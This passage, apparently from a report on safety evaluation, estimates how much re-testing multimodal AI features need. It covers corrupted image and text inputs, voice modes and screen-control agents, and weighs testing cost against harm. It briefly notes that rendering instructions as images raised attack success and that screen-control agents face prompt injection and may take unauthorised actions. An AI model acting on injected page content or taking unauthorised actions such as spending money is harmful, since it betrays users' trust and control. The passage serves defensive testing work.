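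Testing images and text separately missed some failures. Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in all 40 tests with only one input damaged, 26% and 29% failed in at least one of the 400 combinations with both damaged. Each question had 400 chances to fail, however, and fewer than 0.6% of the answers were wrong. The smaller figure describes the risk to a user who sends one blurry photo with one typing error, but a developer who wants to know which requests are fragile needs the larger ones.

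The next table shows what share of the fragile questions each method found with 25 tests per question.

| How testers chose the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that had broken other models | 80% | 80% |

Testing each pair of image and text damage types once, which takes 25 tests, did only moderately better than choosing tests at random. Each pair was tested at only one of 16 possible combinations of strength, and many failures occurred at the other 15. Testing the strongest damage first worked better, but 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 pairs at maximum strength failed at other combinations of strength.

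Past failures were the best guide, but Wan and Wang estimate that collecting them from other models takes at least 327,000 answers, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 to screen a new model on 300 questions. A company adding its first voice mode won't have a record of past failures. It could start with the pairwise tests, add the combinations it considers most dangerous, and save every failure it finds to help test the next version.

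### A text renderer, a voice mode and screen control

Suppose a developer adds a *renderer*, which turns long typed messages into pictures of text before the model reads them. The model now receives images, but users can't send anything new. The developer still needs a matched test, because *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that turning instructions into images raised the attack success rate in most of its scenarios. A reasonable start would be to test about 280 requests in both forms and check that the model can read the images. A text judge still works, and the renderer adds no harms that text can't carry.

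Adding a voice mode requires more testing. For the assistant that already accepts text and images, testing 400 requests in typed form and in four new input combinations produces 2,000 answers. The recordings should vary in tone, which made a large difference with Qwen2-Audio. Voice imitation and missed distress would each take another 300 tests. People will have to score many of these, because current automated audio judges are poor at interpreting tone.

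Screen control changes what the model can do as well as what it can see. It can spend money, delete files and read pages written by strangers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, recommends targeted tests for minor changes but says that a change in physical authority or exposure to hazards may require a new evaluation of the whole system. The same reasoning applies to software agents that can do serious harm, such as emptying a bank account.

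| Feature | What is new | Size of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Text renderer | The form of the same words | About 560 answers, mostly scored by software |
| Voice mode | Tone, noise and spoken replies | About 2,600 answers, many scored by people |
| Screen control | Actions and content from strangers | Hundreds of complete tasks, plus repeated attacks |

The case for a full evaluation is strong for screen control. Most screen-control tasks have no typed equivalent, so matched requests are only a small part of the testing. OpenAI found that tests are most useful when they match the length and variety of real tasks. Showing that unauthorised actions occur in fewer than 1% of tasks would take 300 different tasks in which none occurred. At 20 minutes each, that would be 100 hours of running time, not counting prompt-injection tests.

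### Comparing the cost with the harm

A rough calculation can show whether a test is worth running. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests with images a day and one in 1,000 asks for something harmful. If the share of unsafe answers to those 100 requests rises from 5% to 10%, the service gives five more harmful answers a day, or about 1,800 a year. A paired test with 560 answers, each checked by a person for $5, costs $2,800. If it leads to a fix, that is about $1.50 for each harmful answer prevented in the first year. Even if the developer thought there was only a one-in-four chance of such a rise, the expected cost would be about $6. (The fix itself and any delay would cost extra.)

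For an internal tool with 100 such requests a day, the same test would prevent about two harmful answers a year, at roughly $1,500 each. That is a lot to pay to prevent an offensive joke but very little to prevent a poisoning, so how much to test depends on the severity of the harm as well as the number of users. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and whether it created the constraint itself. A small company's limited budget is a better reason for a lighter test than a launch date that a large company chose.

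A developer that can't afford enough testing can release the system for fewer uses. Reynolds suggests that small organisations combine a modest local test with a trial in which the system runs alongside normal work but its answers aren't used, and then approve only a narrow use. For example, a voice mode could answer questions about opening hours and deliveries but send medical questions back to text.
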